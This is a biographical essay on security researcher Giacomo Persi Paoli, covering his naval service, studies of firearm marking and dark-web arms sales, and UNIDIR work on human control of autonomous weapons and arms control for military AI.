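# Giacomo Persi Paoli: a career from the Italian Navy and RAND Europe to UNIDIR

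## Naval service, education and first work on small arms, to the early 2010s

Giacomo Persi Paoli is an Italian researcher on international security. He spent 14 years as an officer in the Italian Navy, worked at the research institute RAND Europe, and then headed the Security and Technology Programme of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which studies how cyber operations, AI and other new technologies affect international security. His earliest research was on guns and the serial numbers on them.

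UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN, founded in 1980 and based in Geneva, where most multilateral disarmament talks take place. Governments and donor foundations fund it voluntarily, and its authors speak for themselves, not for the UN. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN Secretariat, supports the negotiations and agreements themselves. For his first large study, *Comparative Analysis of Post-Manufacture Marking Instruments and Practices for Small Arms*, Persi Paoli (2009) surveyed governments for UNIDIR, using the official list of national contacts that UNODA's Conventional Arms Branch published.

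Arms control means agreed limits on the number and type of weapons states hold, where they deploy them and how they use them. In *Controlling the Proliferation of SALW*, Sears writes that the Cold War agenda focused on verifiable treaties, mainly on nuclear weapons, and neglected small arms and light weapons (SALW), which one person or a small crew can carry and use. Confidence-building measures are less demanding than arms control. States can keep all their weapons, but they exchange information or notify one another of activities such as exercises, so that nobody mistakes a routine movement for an attack.

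### The navy and three degrees

Persi Paoli was a warfare officer, which in most navies means one who works on a ship's operations and combat rather than its engines or supplies. The fullest account of his service is *Dr Giacomo Persi Paoli*, a profile from the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) at Cambridge. He took part in maritime interdiction (stopping and searching vessels), including counter-piracy in the Horn of Africa, and in migration surveillance and rescue in the southern Mediterranean. Encompass' *Giacomo Persi Paoli* also mentions the rescue of migrants at sea. UNIDIR's *Giacomo Persi Paoli* also gives the length of his service as 14 years, but none of the three profiles gives his rank, his ships or any dates.

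He holds master's degrees in political science from the University of Pisa and in international affairs and diplomacy from the University of Trieste, though the World Economic Forum's *Giacomo Persi Paoli* lists only the Pisa degree. By May 2009 he had both degrees and was working towards a doctorate in economic theory and institutions at the University of Rome Tor Vergata while still a naval officer.

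The thesis, *The Economics of Small Arms Trade*, dates from 2011 and has three chapters. One models a civil war under an arms embargo and shows that illicit gun supplies distort the embargo's effect in favour of one side, which can influence the outcome. Another uses the Italian defence ministry's contract bulletins for 2005 to 2009 to study how armed forces buy ammunition. He concludes that this market does not fit the standard theory of defence procurement, and that European procurement rules have serious limits for buying ammunition. The last chapter examines what predicts whether a state obeys the duty to mark imported firearms. He had to build all the datasets himself, since states seldom publish figures on guns. For the last chapter he used a global survey of import marking, apparently the one he had run for UNIDIR.

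### Why a gun needs a second set of marks

*Marking and Tracing* (2021), a briefing by the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA), starts from the point that police cannot trace a firearm they cannot identify. Manufacturers normally mark a gun with their name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. Those marks lead back to the factory, but the gun may have left it decades ago and had several owners since.

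A state may add a post-manufacture mark when a gun enters the country, when it moves from government stocks to civilians, or when police seize it and keep it for their own use. The import mark, the main subject of the 2009 study, identifies the importing country and sometimes the year and the importer. It shows investigators which country last imported the gun legally, which gives them a good place to start looking for the point where it was diverted to the black market. Persi Paoli acknowledged that the mark cannot prevent diversion.

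In a hypothetical case, police somewhere in Africa seize a rifle that a dealer once imported legally into South Africa. The number in this example is the sample that South Africa gave in its reply to the survey.

1. The police read the maker's marks: manufacturer, country and serial number.
2. On the barrel, frame or receiver they also find ZA 09 1234 77. ZA stands for South Africa, and 09 presumably for the year.
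3. They send the number to the South African Police Service, which issues these numbers and links each to an importer's name and address.
4. They ask the importer who bought the rifle, put the same question to the buyer, and carry on until somebody cannot account for it. The rifle probably left the legal market near that gap.

Without the import mark, anyone tracing the rifle would have to start at the factory and follow it through every export and resale, perhaps in countries that kept no records. A Swiss army rifle can be traced in fewer steps. Besides its weapon number, it carries an A for the armed forces, a shield with the Swiss cross, the letters W+K for approval by the federal weapons inspectors, and a proof stamp from test firing. If one is found in the wrong hands, investigators can use these marks to identify it as a Swiss army weapon and start with the Swiss Armed Forces' own records.

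### What the 2009 study found

By then, six international and regional agreements dealt with such marks, but no one had comprehensively studied what states did about them. Canada's foreign ministry paid for such a study, which Persi Paoli led at UNIDIR.

He first compared the six texts. The only points common to all six were that they refer to post-manufacture marking and provide for marking at import. Five require the mark to show the country of import, four the year, and two the importer's name. Southern Africa's operating procedures prescribe stamping to a depth of at least 0.2 millimetres. The International Tracing Instrument, a politically binding UN text of 2005, leaves the method to each state, requiring only that marks be easy to see and read, durable and, "as far as technically possible, recoverable". A government that had joined several of these agreements could therefore meet the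 requirements of one but not another.

For the survey, Persi Paoli sent a questionnaire to 146 national contacts and received 48 replies by mid-April 2009. For another 46 states, he used the reports they filed with the UN in 2008. Of these 94 states, 34 had legal provisions on post-manufacture or import marking, 23 were drafting or revising theirs, and 37 had none. He could confirm such a requirement in just 24 of the 101 parties and signatories to the UN Firearms Protocol, the only legally binding global treaty on illicit firearms.

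The study also puts the share of states with provisions at 42 per cent, although 34 out of 94 is 36 per cent. The higher figure is a plain average of eight regional percentages, so five Middle Eastern states count as much as some two dozen in the European Union. The 36 per cent is the better guide, but it is still approximate because the annex of participating states lists Denmark in both groups and Tanzania twice. Having a law also does not guarantee that guns are marked. Romania reported that it had the legislation but lacked the resources and equipment to enforce it.

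The most common complaint was a lack of resources. African states in particular, and some in Latin America, wanted marking machines, people who could use them, and help drafting laws. Australia raised different objections. Its experts feared that marking a finished gun could damage its structure or reduce its accuracy, and they did not see how to mark a polymer frame properly. They also expected criminals to file off any conspicuous import mark, since about 15 per cent of the guns traced in Australia already had defaced serial numbers. This last objection seems the weakest of the three, because a criminal who removes the import mark leaves the police roughly where they would have been without it. The polymer problem is harder and has persisted. IANSA's *Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls* (2026) still lists polymers and modular designs among the developments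 that could disrupt controls. Persi Paoli printed the Australian reply in an annex and did not try to answer it.

His own proposals were modest, and all concerned further research. He wanted a practitioner's guide to good marking practice and a standard checklist for national reports. He also suggested studying regional organisations more closely, with East Africa's Regional Centre on Small Arms as the model because it had trained officials and donated electronic marking machines to several of its members.

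### Four ways to mark a gun

The 2009 study contained little about the machines. Persi Paoli discussed them in *The Method behind the Mark*, a Small Arms Survey brief from December 2010 that partly serves the purpose of the guide he had proposed.

He compared four marking methods. Stamping presses characters into the metal with a die. Dot peen, or micro-percussion, hammers them in as rows of dots with a vibrating stylus. Scribing cuts them with a blade or hardened pin, and a laser burns them into the surface. Stamping and dot peen deform the metal, while scribing and lasers remove it. This difference matters when someone files off the number. Stamping alters the structure of the metal below the visible mark, so a laboratory can sometimes read the number after the surface has gone. A cut or burned number can't be recovered this way.

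| Method | Entry-level machine, 2010 (US$) | Time for 20 characters | Recovery of a defaced mark | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamping | 5,500–6,800 | Not given | About 50 per cent on metal | Can damage an assembled gun |
| Dot peen | 6,800–9,000 | 7–8 seconds | Possible, but unproven on firearms | Noisy; coarse marks |
| Scribing | 16,000–19,000 | 16 seconds | No | Cutter needs frequent sharpening |
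| Laser | 41,000–48,000 | 4 seconds | No | Price; needs a safety cabinet or sealed room |

The price of a machine matters less as the number of guns grows. At the top of each price range in the brief, with basic training and ten years of maintenance included, a laser costs about $60,000 and a dot peen machine a little over $14,000. That works out to $60 against $14 per gun for 1,000 guns, and about $1.20 against 30 cents for 50,000, before labour and electricity.

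Persi Paoli concluded that no single marking method would suit every state. He recommended lasers for states that produced guns extensively or imported thousands a year, if they could afford them. He recommended dot peen for states with smaller budgets and for neighbouring states that wanted to share a machine and move it between them. Scribing might suit countries that dealt mainly in privately owned guns, where appearance matters. He also advised that every gun should ideally carry at least one stamped or dot-peened mark, so that police had some chance of recovering the mark.

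That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with the preference for lasers. A state that buys only a laser adds marks that nobody can recover once they are erased, so it depends on the manufacturer having stamped the gun. The state cannot easily stamp the gun itself, because the pressure may damage an assembled weapon. The remaining option is dot peen, but according to the Small Arms Survey brief, its recoverability on firearms had yet to be determined. No method leaves a recoverable mark on plastic frames. Makers often embed a small metal tag with the serial number in these frames, but a thief can remove it without disabling the gun.

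The evidence was also fairly thin. Three suppliers returned his questionnaire, and he supplemented their answers with catalogues and a visit to one of them, so much of the data on price and performance came from companies that sell the machines. The speeds come from a test on a steel plate, and the 50 per cent recovery rate comes from correspondence with one expert, Ilhan Berkol. The brief was probably still useful to a government choosing its first machine, but the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the individual numbers, and the prices are now 16 years old.

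### Ammunition, Ottawa and the missing dates

He wrote the brief as a consultant to the Small Arms Survey, an independent research project at Geneva's Graduate Institute funded by Switzerland and other governments. Much of his other work there concerned ammunition. His chapter in *Surveying Europe's Production and Procurement of Small Arms and Light Weapons Ammunition* (King, 2010) covered what Italy's forces bought and used and what the country exported. He also contributed to a chapter of the Survey's 2010 yearbook. That chapter valued the authorised international trade in ammunition for small arms and light weapons at $4.3 billion a year, according to the summary at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The Survey had previously estimated the entire trade, including guns and parts, at $4 billion.

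In another brief, *Ammunition Marking* (2011), Persi Paoli examined how far marks on cartridges and their packaging could help to trace them, a matter on which arms control specialists disagreed. Cartridges are small and fragile, so manufacturers generally stamp the case before they add the primer and other components. He reported in a research note (Small Arms Survey, 2013) that some manufacturers had begun to use lasers, which avoid the problems of space and pressure. Grand-Clément and Kondor (2022) thanked him as a reviewer of their UNIDIR report, also titled *Ammunition Marking*.

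In 2011 he was a visiting fellow at the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa. His biography there describes him as a consultant for the Small Arms Survey, an Italian Navy officer and a doctoral candidate. It appears to date from late 2010, since it lists the December brief as forthcoming. It does not describe what he did in Ottawa or how long he stayed.

Biographies from 2009 and 2010 show that Persi Paoli's naval service overlapped with his research, so the years spent on each cannot simply be added together. CSaP's later profile can give the impression that one followed the other, because it lists his 14 years in the navy before RAND Europe and then his research for UNODA, UNIDIR and the Small Arms Survey. His consultancy for UNODA's Conventional Arms Branch in New York came before the UNIDIR project, and so before May 2009, but its length is unknown. An undated biography at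 The Conversation still describes him as a naval officer and doctoral candidate, and refers to the UNIDIR project as past work. None of these accounts gives the year he left the navy.

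## Research and management at RAND Europe, to 2019

RAND Europe is the not-for-profit European arm of RAND, an American policy research organisation. Its clients include governments, armed forces and international bodies. The Dutch Ministry of Security and Justice commissioned RAND Europe's study of the online drugs trade, and Persi Paoli's team later applied similar methods to guns.

### From senior analyst to associate director

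He left the Italian Navy in late 2013 and went to RAND, according to Protothema's *Migrant crisis in the Mediterranean* (2017). If he had served 14 years by then, he joined the navy around 1999. The article describes him as joining RAND as a research leader, but the interviewer in RAND's *How to Solve the Mediterranean's Migrant Crisis* (2015) called him a senior analyst in May 2015, so he probably started at that lower grade.

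By July 2017, when his dark-web study came out, Persi Paoli was a research leader, the title given in Gizmodo's *Most Guns Sold on the Dark Web*. In that post he ran the National Security and Resilience portfolio. His October 2018 paper for UNODA lists him as associate director of the Defence, Security and Infrastructure group in the author's note but still as a research leader in the contact details, so the promotion was probably recent. CSaP's profile, which links him to a conference on 26 June 2019, also lists him as head of RAND Europe's Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies.

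The World Economic Forum's profile, written after he moved to UNIDIR, describes his RAND portfolio as defence and security science, technology and innovation. It does not name the studies or give the date he took over the portfolio. During his time at RAND, his clients included NATO, the European Commission, the European Defence Agency, the EU's border agency, the British Ministry of Defence and the Australian Navy.

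### The Mediterranean Foresight Forum

While still a senior analyst, he led the Mediterranean Foresight Forum, a RAND project on the region's political, economic and social instability and the migration crisis. He told RAND that the project came from frustration at how simplistically people were presenting the problem.

He had seen part of it himself as a lieutenant on an Italian frigate off Libya. He was on board when an old wooden fishing boat appeared on the radar at dusk, and the crew saved 400 people that night. It was the first of about half a dozen rescues in which he took part. Protothema presents those nights as a reminder, during the project, of what was at stake. They may also have shaped his argument, since rescuing people at sea does not address their reasons for boarding the boats.

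The forum's researchers traced the crisis back to the failures of the Arab Spring, the wars in Syria and Libya, and divisions among European governments. They also mapped the smuggling routes and traced how the money moved. They found that the black markets in Libya that supplied migrants with false passports and flimsy boats could also deliver hashish to European dealers and shoulder-fired missiles to Syrian fighters. A government that treated migration, drugs and terrorism as separate problems would miss these connections. Persi Paoli co-wrote a paper for the forum with Michael McNerney, a senior researcher at RAND in the United States, and Sarah Grand-Clement, who later worked at UNIDIR. The paper, which RAND also published in Arabic, opened with a similar argument that the region's problems needed solutions that crossed institutional boundaries.

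The researchers wanted more ships in the Mediterranean, more border staff and much better intelligence sharing. They also proposed trade deals to stabilise countries such as Tunisia, and a "diplomatic surge" to produce one strategy for Europe, the United States and NATO. The call for extra patrols was hard to reconcile with the forum's own view that patrols could not stop the migration. Persi Paoli answered that governments had to manage the emergency and begin the long-term work at the same time.

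In the 2015 interview he applied this reasoning to a new EU naval mission to destroy smugglers' boats before they left the shore. He thought it could reduce smuggling, because similar raids had helped against Somali pirates. But he did not expect the effect to last without a wider strategy of prosecuting smugglers, helping the countries that migrants left or crossed, and processing asylum claims so that refugees had a legal route. He saw little prospect of stable cooperation with Libya, which had no national government.

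The comparison with Somali piracy is limited because smugglers, unlike pirates, have paying customers, who are still there after a navy has burned the boats. His proposal on asylum claims is the only one that addresses this demand. It was also the hardest to achieve, because it required EU members to share out refugees, and he was not sure that they would.

### How a foresight exercise works

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, used to test policies rather than to predict one outcome. RAND Europe says it has spent 30 years refining its tools for this work. The centre that Persi Paoli headed now carries it out. Erik Silfversten now leads the centre, according to CSaP's *Erik Silfversten*.

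*The Futures Toolkit*, published by the British Government Office for Science, groups the common tools into three stages. An invented case on the forum's subject shows how they fit together. Suppose an interior ministry asks in 2015 what its coastguard will have to deal with in the central Mediterranean by 2025.

In the first stage, staff look for early signs of change, which is called horizon scanning. They may also question experts over several rounds, showing them the group's anonymous answers between rounds (the Delphi method). They then list the forces behind the changes and rank them by importance and uncertainty. Population growth in West Africa, for example, matters a good deal but is fairly predictable. Whether Libya gets a single government and whether EU states agree to share out asylum seekers matter as much but are uncertain.

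Next the staff work out what those changes could mean by combining the possible answers to the two uncertain questions into four scenarios and writing a short, plausible account of each. The scenarios range from the easiest, in which Libya has a government and the EU shares the burden, to the hardest, in which Libya stays divided and each coastal state copes alone.

In the last stage, called stress-testing, they test the ministry's plans against all four scenarios. New patrol ships are of some use in every scenario. Training a Libyan coastguard helps only in the two where Libya has a government to command it. The ministry might therefore order the ships now and make the training money conditional on a political settlement. It could also use backcasting, which starts from the future it wants and works backwards to the steps needed.

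The scenarios depend heavily on the two questions chosen at the start. If the staff overlook the question that turns out to matter, all four scenarios will be wrong in the same way. From Protothema's description, the Mediterranean forum seems to have put most of its effort into the first stage.

### Counting guns on the dark web

In July 2016 an 18-year-old killed nine people in Munich with a pistol that police thought had probably come from the dark web. Press reports also linked such sites to the 2015 Paris attacks, but hardly anyone had measured the arms trade there. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council commissioned a study from RAND Europe and the University of Manchester, according to the World Economic Forum's *The dark web, the sale of illegal weapons and the impact on international security* (2018). Persi Paoli, Judith Aldridge, Nathan Ryan and Richard Warnes wrote the report,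 *Behind the Curtain*. RAND Europe launched it on 20 July 2017 with support from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2017). Persi Paoli later summarised it for diplomats in UNODA's *Occasional Papers No. 32* (2018).

The dark web is the part of the internet that search engines do not index and that people reach with software such as Tor, which conceals their identity. Most of the study concerns cryptomarkets, sites where many sellers advertise and buyers pay in cryptocurrency. The site usually holds the money until the goods arrive, and the buyer can then leave a review. The researchers needed these reviews to estimate sales.

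The team began with a public directory that listed 24 markets in English or French, and gained access to 18 of them. Fifteen of the 18 either allowed arms sales or had no rule against them. Between 19 and 25 September 2016, the team used a program that Aldridge had designed with David Décary-Hétu of the University of Montreal to copy 167,693 listings from 12 markets. Only 811 of these, or 0.5 per cent, were related to arms, and the researchers sorted them by hand. They found 60 seller accounts with firearms listings and, by matching the sellers' encryption keys, estimated that the accounts belonged to 52 different sellers.

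To estimate sales, they counted each review as one sale. They divided the number of reviews on a listing by the days since the oldest one, then multiplied by 30 to get a monthly rate. A $1,000 pistol with four reviews, the oldest posted 60 days earlier, would count as two sales and $2,000 a month.

| Product | Listings | Listings with a sale | Estimated sales per month | Estimated revenue per month (US$) |
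|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 339 | 44 | 56 | 74,733 |
| Digital products | 222 | 50 | 41 | 212 |
| Other weapons | 178 | 75 | 101 | 3,616 |
| Ammunition | 54 | 32 | 35 | 2,954 |
| Explosives | 6 | 3 | 2 | 541 |

Parts and accessories account for the other 12 listings. Leaving out "other weapons", such as knives, batons and stun guns, the researchers estimated 136 sales a month, worth about $80,000. RAND's earlier study had put drug sales on cryptomarkets at $14.2 million a month. Persi Paoli told Vice that the arms trade "is big enough to generate a lot of noise". He argued that even 136 sales a month should worry governments because of the harm one buyer can do with a single gun.

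Pistols made up 84 per cent of the firearms listings and nearly all the gun sales. They were often expensive, with the average Glock costing about 50 per cent more than the most expensive new one in American shops. The RAND team had checked only a few retail prices, and Persi Paoli offered the comparison as an illustration. Carne reports in *Dark web weapons trade 'could grow, travel and change very quickly'* that later work by Thomas Holt and colleagues at Michigan State University also found mainly handguns, but at roughly legal-market prices.

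### How far the figures can be trusted

Persi Paoli acknowledged most of the study's weaknesses. The method relied on reviews, so it missed some sales that buyers did not review and counted some fake reviews by sellers as sales. The researchers could not tell a dealer from a swindler or an undercover police officer. A German television journalist tried to buy a Kalashnikov for $800 in Bitcoin and got nothing. The estimates exclude shops run by a single seller because these publish no usable sales data, although the team found eight that listed arms. The data cover a single week. AlphaBay, which had just over half of the arms listings, had closed by October 2018 after a police operation.

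The formula has another problem that he did not list. It counts days from the oldest review, so a listing with one very recent sale gets a high monthly rate. The only British listing with any gun sales has an estimated six a month, worth $5,043. Twelve reviews in 60 days would give that rate, but so would a single review left five days before the team copied the page. Fewer than 50 gun listings showed any sales, so a handful of such cases could shift the total considerably, and the $80,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

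The figures on origin are somewhat firmer. Sellers said they shipped from the United States in 201 of the 339 firearms listings, about 59 per cent. Those listings produced 55 per cent of the estimated gun sales but only a third of the revenue, because American guns were cheaper. Denmark came second among named countries with 44 listings, but none had a recorded sale, so counting listings alone would wrongly suggest that it was a major supplier.

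Where the guns went is much less certain. Persi Paoli wrote that sales to Europe generated about five times as much revenue as sales to the United States. But sellers who offered to ship worldwide took 92 per cent of the revenue, and nobody knows where their buyers lived. The comparison therefore rests on six listings restricted to Europe or Germany and one restricted to the United States. His finding that most of the trade was international is uncertain for the same reason. An American who offered to ship worldwide may well have sold to other Americans, so the data show that sellers were willing to send guns abroad, but not how often they did.

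### Parcels, printed parts and old treaties

Before finishing the report, the team discussed the trade with police and policy specialists at a workshop in March 2017, where one participant said that dark-web traffickers had so far "dealt in parcels, not shipping containers". Even the larger orders usually involved only two to six guns, and sellers took weapons apart and posted them in several packages. Persi Paoli concluded in the UNODA paper that dark-web markets were unlikely to supply a war but could suit a lone attacker or a small gang. They might also attract people the police had no reason to watch, including minors, and owners who wanted to sell a legal or inherited gun without a trace.

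Marking, a subject of his earlier work, came up again in the firearms listings. Sellers mentioned in nine listings that the serial number was gone and quoted the number in two, and one seller offered to remove it on request. The program could not collect photographs, which would probably have revealed more. He still thought that efforts should start with marking, record-keeping and secure storage, because dark-web sellers have to get their guns from somewhere. UNODC's Global Firearms Programme examined three treaties for the project, including the Firearms Protocol, and found that they already offered a highly relevant framework. Several countries prominent in the data had not joined the protocol.

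The digital products worried him, although they brought in only $212 a month. Of the 222 listings, 208 were manuals for making guns or explosives and 11 offered files for 3D printers. Six of those 11 covered a range of models and parts, and one pack listed 35 items. Buyers receive the products online, so customs officers have no parcel to inspect. He thought people were more likely to print a replacement for the part bearing the serial number than a complete gun. Replacing that part would defeat the tracing system he had spent years studying. He acknowledged that the result depended on the file, the printer, the material and the assembler's skill, but he thought the risk could grow as printers improved.

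Persi Paoli suggested that arms control officials, who had little experience of the dark web, draw on UN work on cybersecurity. In 2015 a group of government experts had recommended 11 voluntary norms for states' use of information technology. One called on states to exchange information and help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist uses. The experts had not mentioned the dark web, but Persi Paoli argued that selling guns there was plainly a criminal use of the technology.

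## Heading UNIDIR's technology programme, 2019 to 2023

UNIDIR started its Security and Technology Programme in January 2019, when Persi Paoli was still at RAND Europe. He apparently stayed there until at least June. On 31 March 2020 UNIDIR published a study he had co-written, so he probably moved between those dates. In August 2020 his title was Programme Lead for Security and Technology, and UNIDIR later called him Head of Programme.

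It is unclear whether anyone led the programme before him. Kerstin Vignard is the closest to a predecessor. She set up UNIDIR's work on autonomous weapons and led it from 2013 to 2018. She was then Deputy to the Director, and by 2020 she was leading the UNIDIR team that supported UN negotiations on cybersecurity. Her biography from that year does not mention that she headed the new programme.

### Remit, money and growth

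According to the institute's annual report to the General Assembly (United Nations, 2019), the programme aimed to support international norms for responsible use of technology, improve governments' understanding of how digital technology could destabilise relations between them, and explore how arms control could adapt. It began with a Cyber Policy Portal, an online collection of every member state's cyber policies, which had drawn 4,700 users from 143 states by mid-April 2019. In February 2020 the programme published *Supply Chain Security in the Cyber Age*, on the risk that attackers reach their victims through a supplier's hardware or software.

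Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft paid for the programme. UNIDIR as a whole was growing quickly. Its publications rose from 42 in 2019 to 52 in 2020 (United Nations, 2021) and 58 in 2021. Its spending rose from $3.1 million in 2018 to an average of close to $6 million a year from 2019 to 2021 (United Nations, 2022). These figures cover every programme, so they are only a rough guide to the growth of Persi Paoli's. Much of the credit belongs to Renata Dwan, UNIDIR's director from March 2018, who doubled the size of its research teams and built the new programmes, according to Chatham House.

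### The iceberg

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 in expert meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Most agree that human control must mean more than the chance to abort an attack at the last moment, but they have found it much harder to agree on what else it should mean.

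*The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) sets out all the decisions that lead to a strike. It presents them as an iceberg, with the strike at the visible tip and the political decision to use force at the bottom. Its central claim is that people make critical decisions long before anyone launches a weapon. A debate about the last few seconds therefore overlooks most of the control that humans already exercise.

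The idea seems to have been largely Merel Ekelhof's. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she had already examined human control by looking at how armed forces choose targets, and the iceberg draws on her 2019 doctoral thesis. Its other listed source is a study of robot swarms that she wrote with Persi Paoli, which UNIDIR published a week later.

In an invented example, a country under invasion wants to use a drone to destroy a fuel depot in an occupied town. The drone can fly there and recognise the depot by itself. The stages of the example follow UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), the Spanish edition of the study.

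1. The government decides to fight in self-defence and sets the political aim of stopping the invasion.
2. Strategic commanders turn that aim into a military objective, which is to cut off the invader's fuel. They permit attacks on fuel stores, put the town's hospital off limits and issue rules of engagement, which may be stricter than the law but never looser. Political leaders set a casualty threshold of five, so any attack expected to kill more than five civilians needs approval from a higher level.
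3. Operational staff find that the depot supplies most of the enemy's tanks, check that it is a lawful target and give it a high priority. They choose a warhead and estimate that it would kill three civilians by day and none at night. Their commander consults a legal adviser and approves an attack at night only.
4. Tactical planners work out the exact timing and the likely secondary explosions. They also decide what the drone should do if it loses contact, and brief its operators.
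5. The drone finds the depot that night. The operators confirm that it is the right one and keep watching. A bus stops beside the fence, so they suspend the attack until it has gone.
6. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and any harm to civilians, and advise whether to attack again.

The casualty threshold determines who must approve the attack, not whether it is lawful. Three expected deaths would be below the threshold, but the attack would still be illegal if the depot were nearly empty and the deaths were excessive compared with the small military gain.

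By the fifth stage, people have already chosen the target, the weapon, the time and the harm they are prepared to cause. The depot example also suits the iceberg well, because a depot does not move and the staff have time. Commanders often have to deal with targets that appear too late for this full process. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), available in English on Digital Watch, calls this dynamic targeting. Its stages are much the same but allow less time for analysis. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli left out self-defence and direct contact between opposing forces, and took much of their terminology from Western military doctrine.

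### Who decides on a particular strike?

The bus in the example shows a weakness in the argument. If the drone had lost contact before the bus arrived, it might have struck anyway. The commander had approved an attack expected to kill nobody, the planners had worked from the same estimate, and the operators could no longer intervene. Although several people would have exercised some control, none would have decided to attack with a bus there.

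Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* sets out an objection from the Red Cross side of the debate that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute for this control in use". On this view, a user must understand the weapon and where it will operate, and designers may have to slow the weapon down so that a person has time to intervene.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli had partly allowed for this and did not argue that early approval was enough. In their sequence, someone must positively identify the target, and any change noticed while tracking it may require a new legal assessment. But the iceberg does not specify which of the late checks a person must carry out and which a machine may take over.

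A later project dealt with that question more directly. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports on six exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries. The experts considered four fictional scenarios in a land war between two states. The scenarios varied in the danger to civilians and in whether the target was fixed or mobile, inhabited or uninhabited, and in a known or unknown location.

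For each step of an attack, the experts chose among four levels of control. Under full direct control, the operator does everything. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs the task, but a person must validate specific actions. With a human "on the loop", the machine continues unless a supervisor intervenes. With the human "off the loop", nobody supervises the machine.

| Step | What the experts tended to prefer |
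|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | Most open to autonomy; lawyers wanted a human in the loop where civilians faced higher risk |
| Make final checks | More human involvement where civilians faced higher risk; lawyers leaned towards full direct control |
| Attack | Strictest control in most situations |
| Assess the result | Widest spread of views; military experts accepted more autonomy than the others |

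These preferences are a fairly good reply to the objection, since most experts wanted the tightest control at the moment of attack, however much planning had come before. The important exception was when the location was known and the risk to civilians was low or nil, as it would be at the fuel depot at night until the bus arrived. In such cases, opinion split almost evenly among all four options, including no supervision.

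The lawyers would accept supervision or a veto in some circumstances, but only assuming that operators could always communicate with the weapon. Where communication was not possible, they wanted technical and military safeguards against unlawful attacks. Military experts disagreed about whether working without a link was an advantage of autonomous weapons or a reason to distrust them.

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "autonomous". The report explains it with the example of a drone that loses contact with its base. An automated routine starts a countdown and, if contact has not returned by the end, flies the drone to a place chosen in advance. An autonomous drone could instead choose its own place to crash, based on its distance from people and buildings, so someone approving its mission cannot know beforehand exactly where it will come down.

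Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that a weapon performing every step without human control or supervision was not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. Their results do not support so strong a conclusion, because the experts reached no consensus and none of the four situations produced a clear case for prohibiting or permitting all autonomy. The scores were meant to start discussions, not to provide statistics. The technical part of the conclusion is also dated, because the experts assumed only incremental progress over the following five to ten years, and AI has advanced much faster than that.

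The exercises also covered only the attack itself, because the organisers dropped the earlier stages after a pilot to leave more time for discussing it. They said they were developing another set of exercises on those stages. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it means that the experts' preferences provide little evidence for or against Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's original claim that the earlier decisions matter so much.

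### Arms control for software that advises

The table-top exercises left out software that helps people plan attacks. Persi Paoli had already examined such software in *Modernizing Arms Control* (2020), written with Vignard, David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament. The paper covers AI that sorts intelligence, predicts an opponent's moves or suggests targets, uses that fall between autonomous weapons and ordinary applications such as logistics. The research included two expert workshops supported by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The RAND Corporation hosted the second.

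The authors argued that arms control specialists had neglected these tools because a human still makes the decision. But a person who relies on a mistaken classification can make a disastrous decision while formally in charge. Armed forces might also adopt the tools quickly, without the oversight and testing they require for weapons.

Some of the dangers they identified come from the technology. A program can detect a tank in a picture more easily than it can classify somebody's behaviour as "hostile", since two people may judge the same act differently. Training data can carry old biases into new decisions, and a program may fail when conditions change. Users may trust the program too readily, or reject good advice because it came from a computer. An enemy can also deceive the program. In one experiment, researchers altered a plastic turtle so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle.

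Another danger is that several systems could react to one another. The paper's example was the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to wipe nearly $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. In a military equivalent, one country's software might classify a routine exercise as preparation for an attack. That country's commanders would put forces on alert, which the other country's software might then report as a threat. Arms control traditionally treats escalation as intentional, but here it could result from errors that neither side understood.

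A new treaty on military AI seemed unlikely in the near future, so they then considered how existing tools could help. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. Governments could agree that this requirement covers AI that supports military decisions. They could also restrict exports of AI chips or the equipment for making them, because algorithms are hard to control at a border. For the short term, the authors placed more hope in voluntary norms, technical standards and confidence-building measures.

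Extending legal reviews seems the most useful of these proposals because it would close the gap in testing that the authors had identified, though each government would still review its own software. Voluntary measures are easier to agree on but, as the authors acknowledged, can be hard to verify and enforce. The American think tank CNAS (2022) argues that stronger checks are difficult to negotiate partly because opening a system to inspection may reassure a rival but also reveal the system's weaknesses.

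The report recommended that technology companies take a larger part in arms control, since much of the expertise was in the private sector. Microsoft, one of the programme's funders, had an interest in that recommendation. The report disclosed Microsoft's sponsorship and mentioned that the company's employees had questioned the ethics of defence contracts. It also anticipated that companies would lead in writing the standards. The case for consulting them is strong, but it does not follow that they should lead.

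### Confidence-building measures for AI

The 2020 report already contained a short list of confidence-building measures. The most accessible was for governments to publish their strategies, policies and directives on military AI, which would make their intentions clearer and give other countries a model for their own rules. The report also suggested regular talks between governments, standards developed jointly with industry, and a neutral international research centre similar to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In the meantime, scientists could exchange knowledge less formally.

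In the exercise example, a published strategy would do little to help the commander judge whether the warning was wrong. Advance notice of the exercise, a much older kind of measure, would give the commander a better reason to doubt the software. Governments could use the proposed talks to agree on such notices. The research centre would address a longer-term problem, the lack of shared knowledge about how these systems fail.

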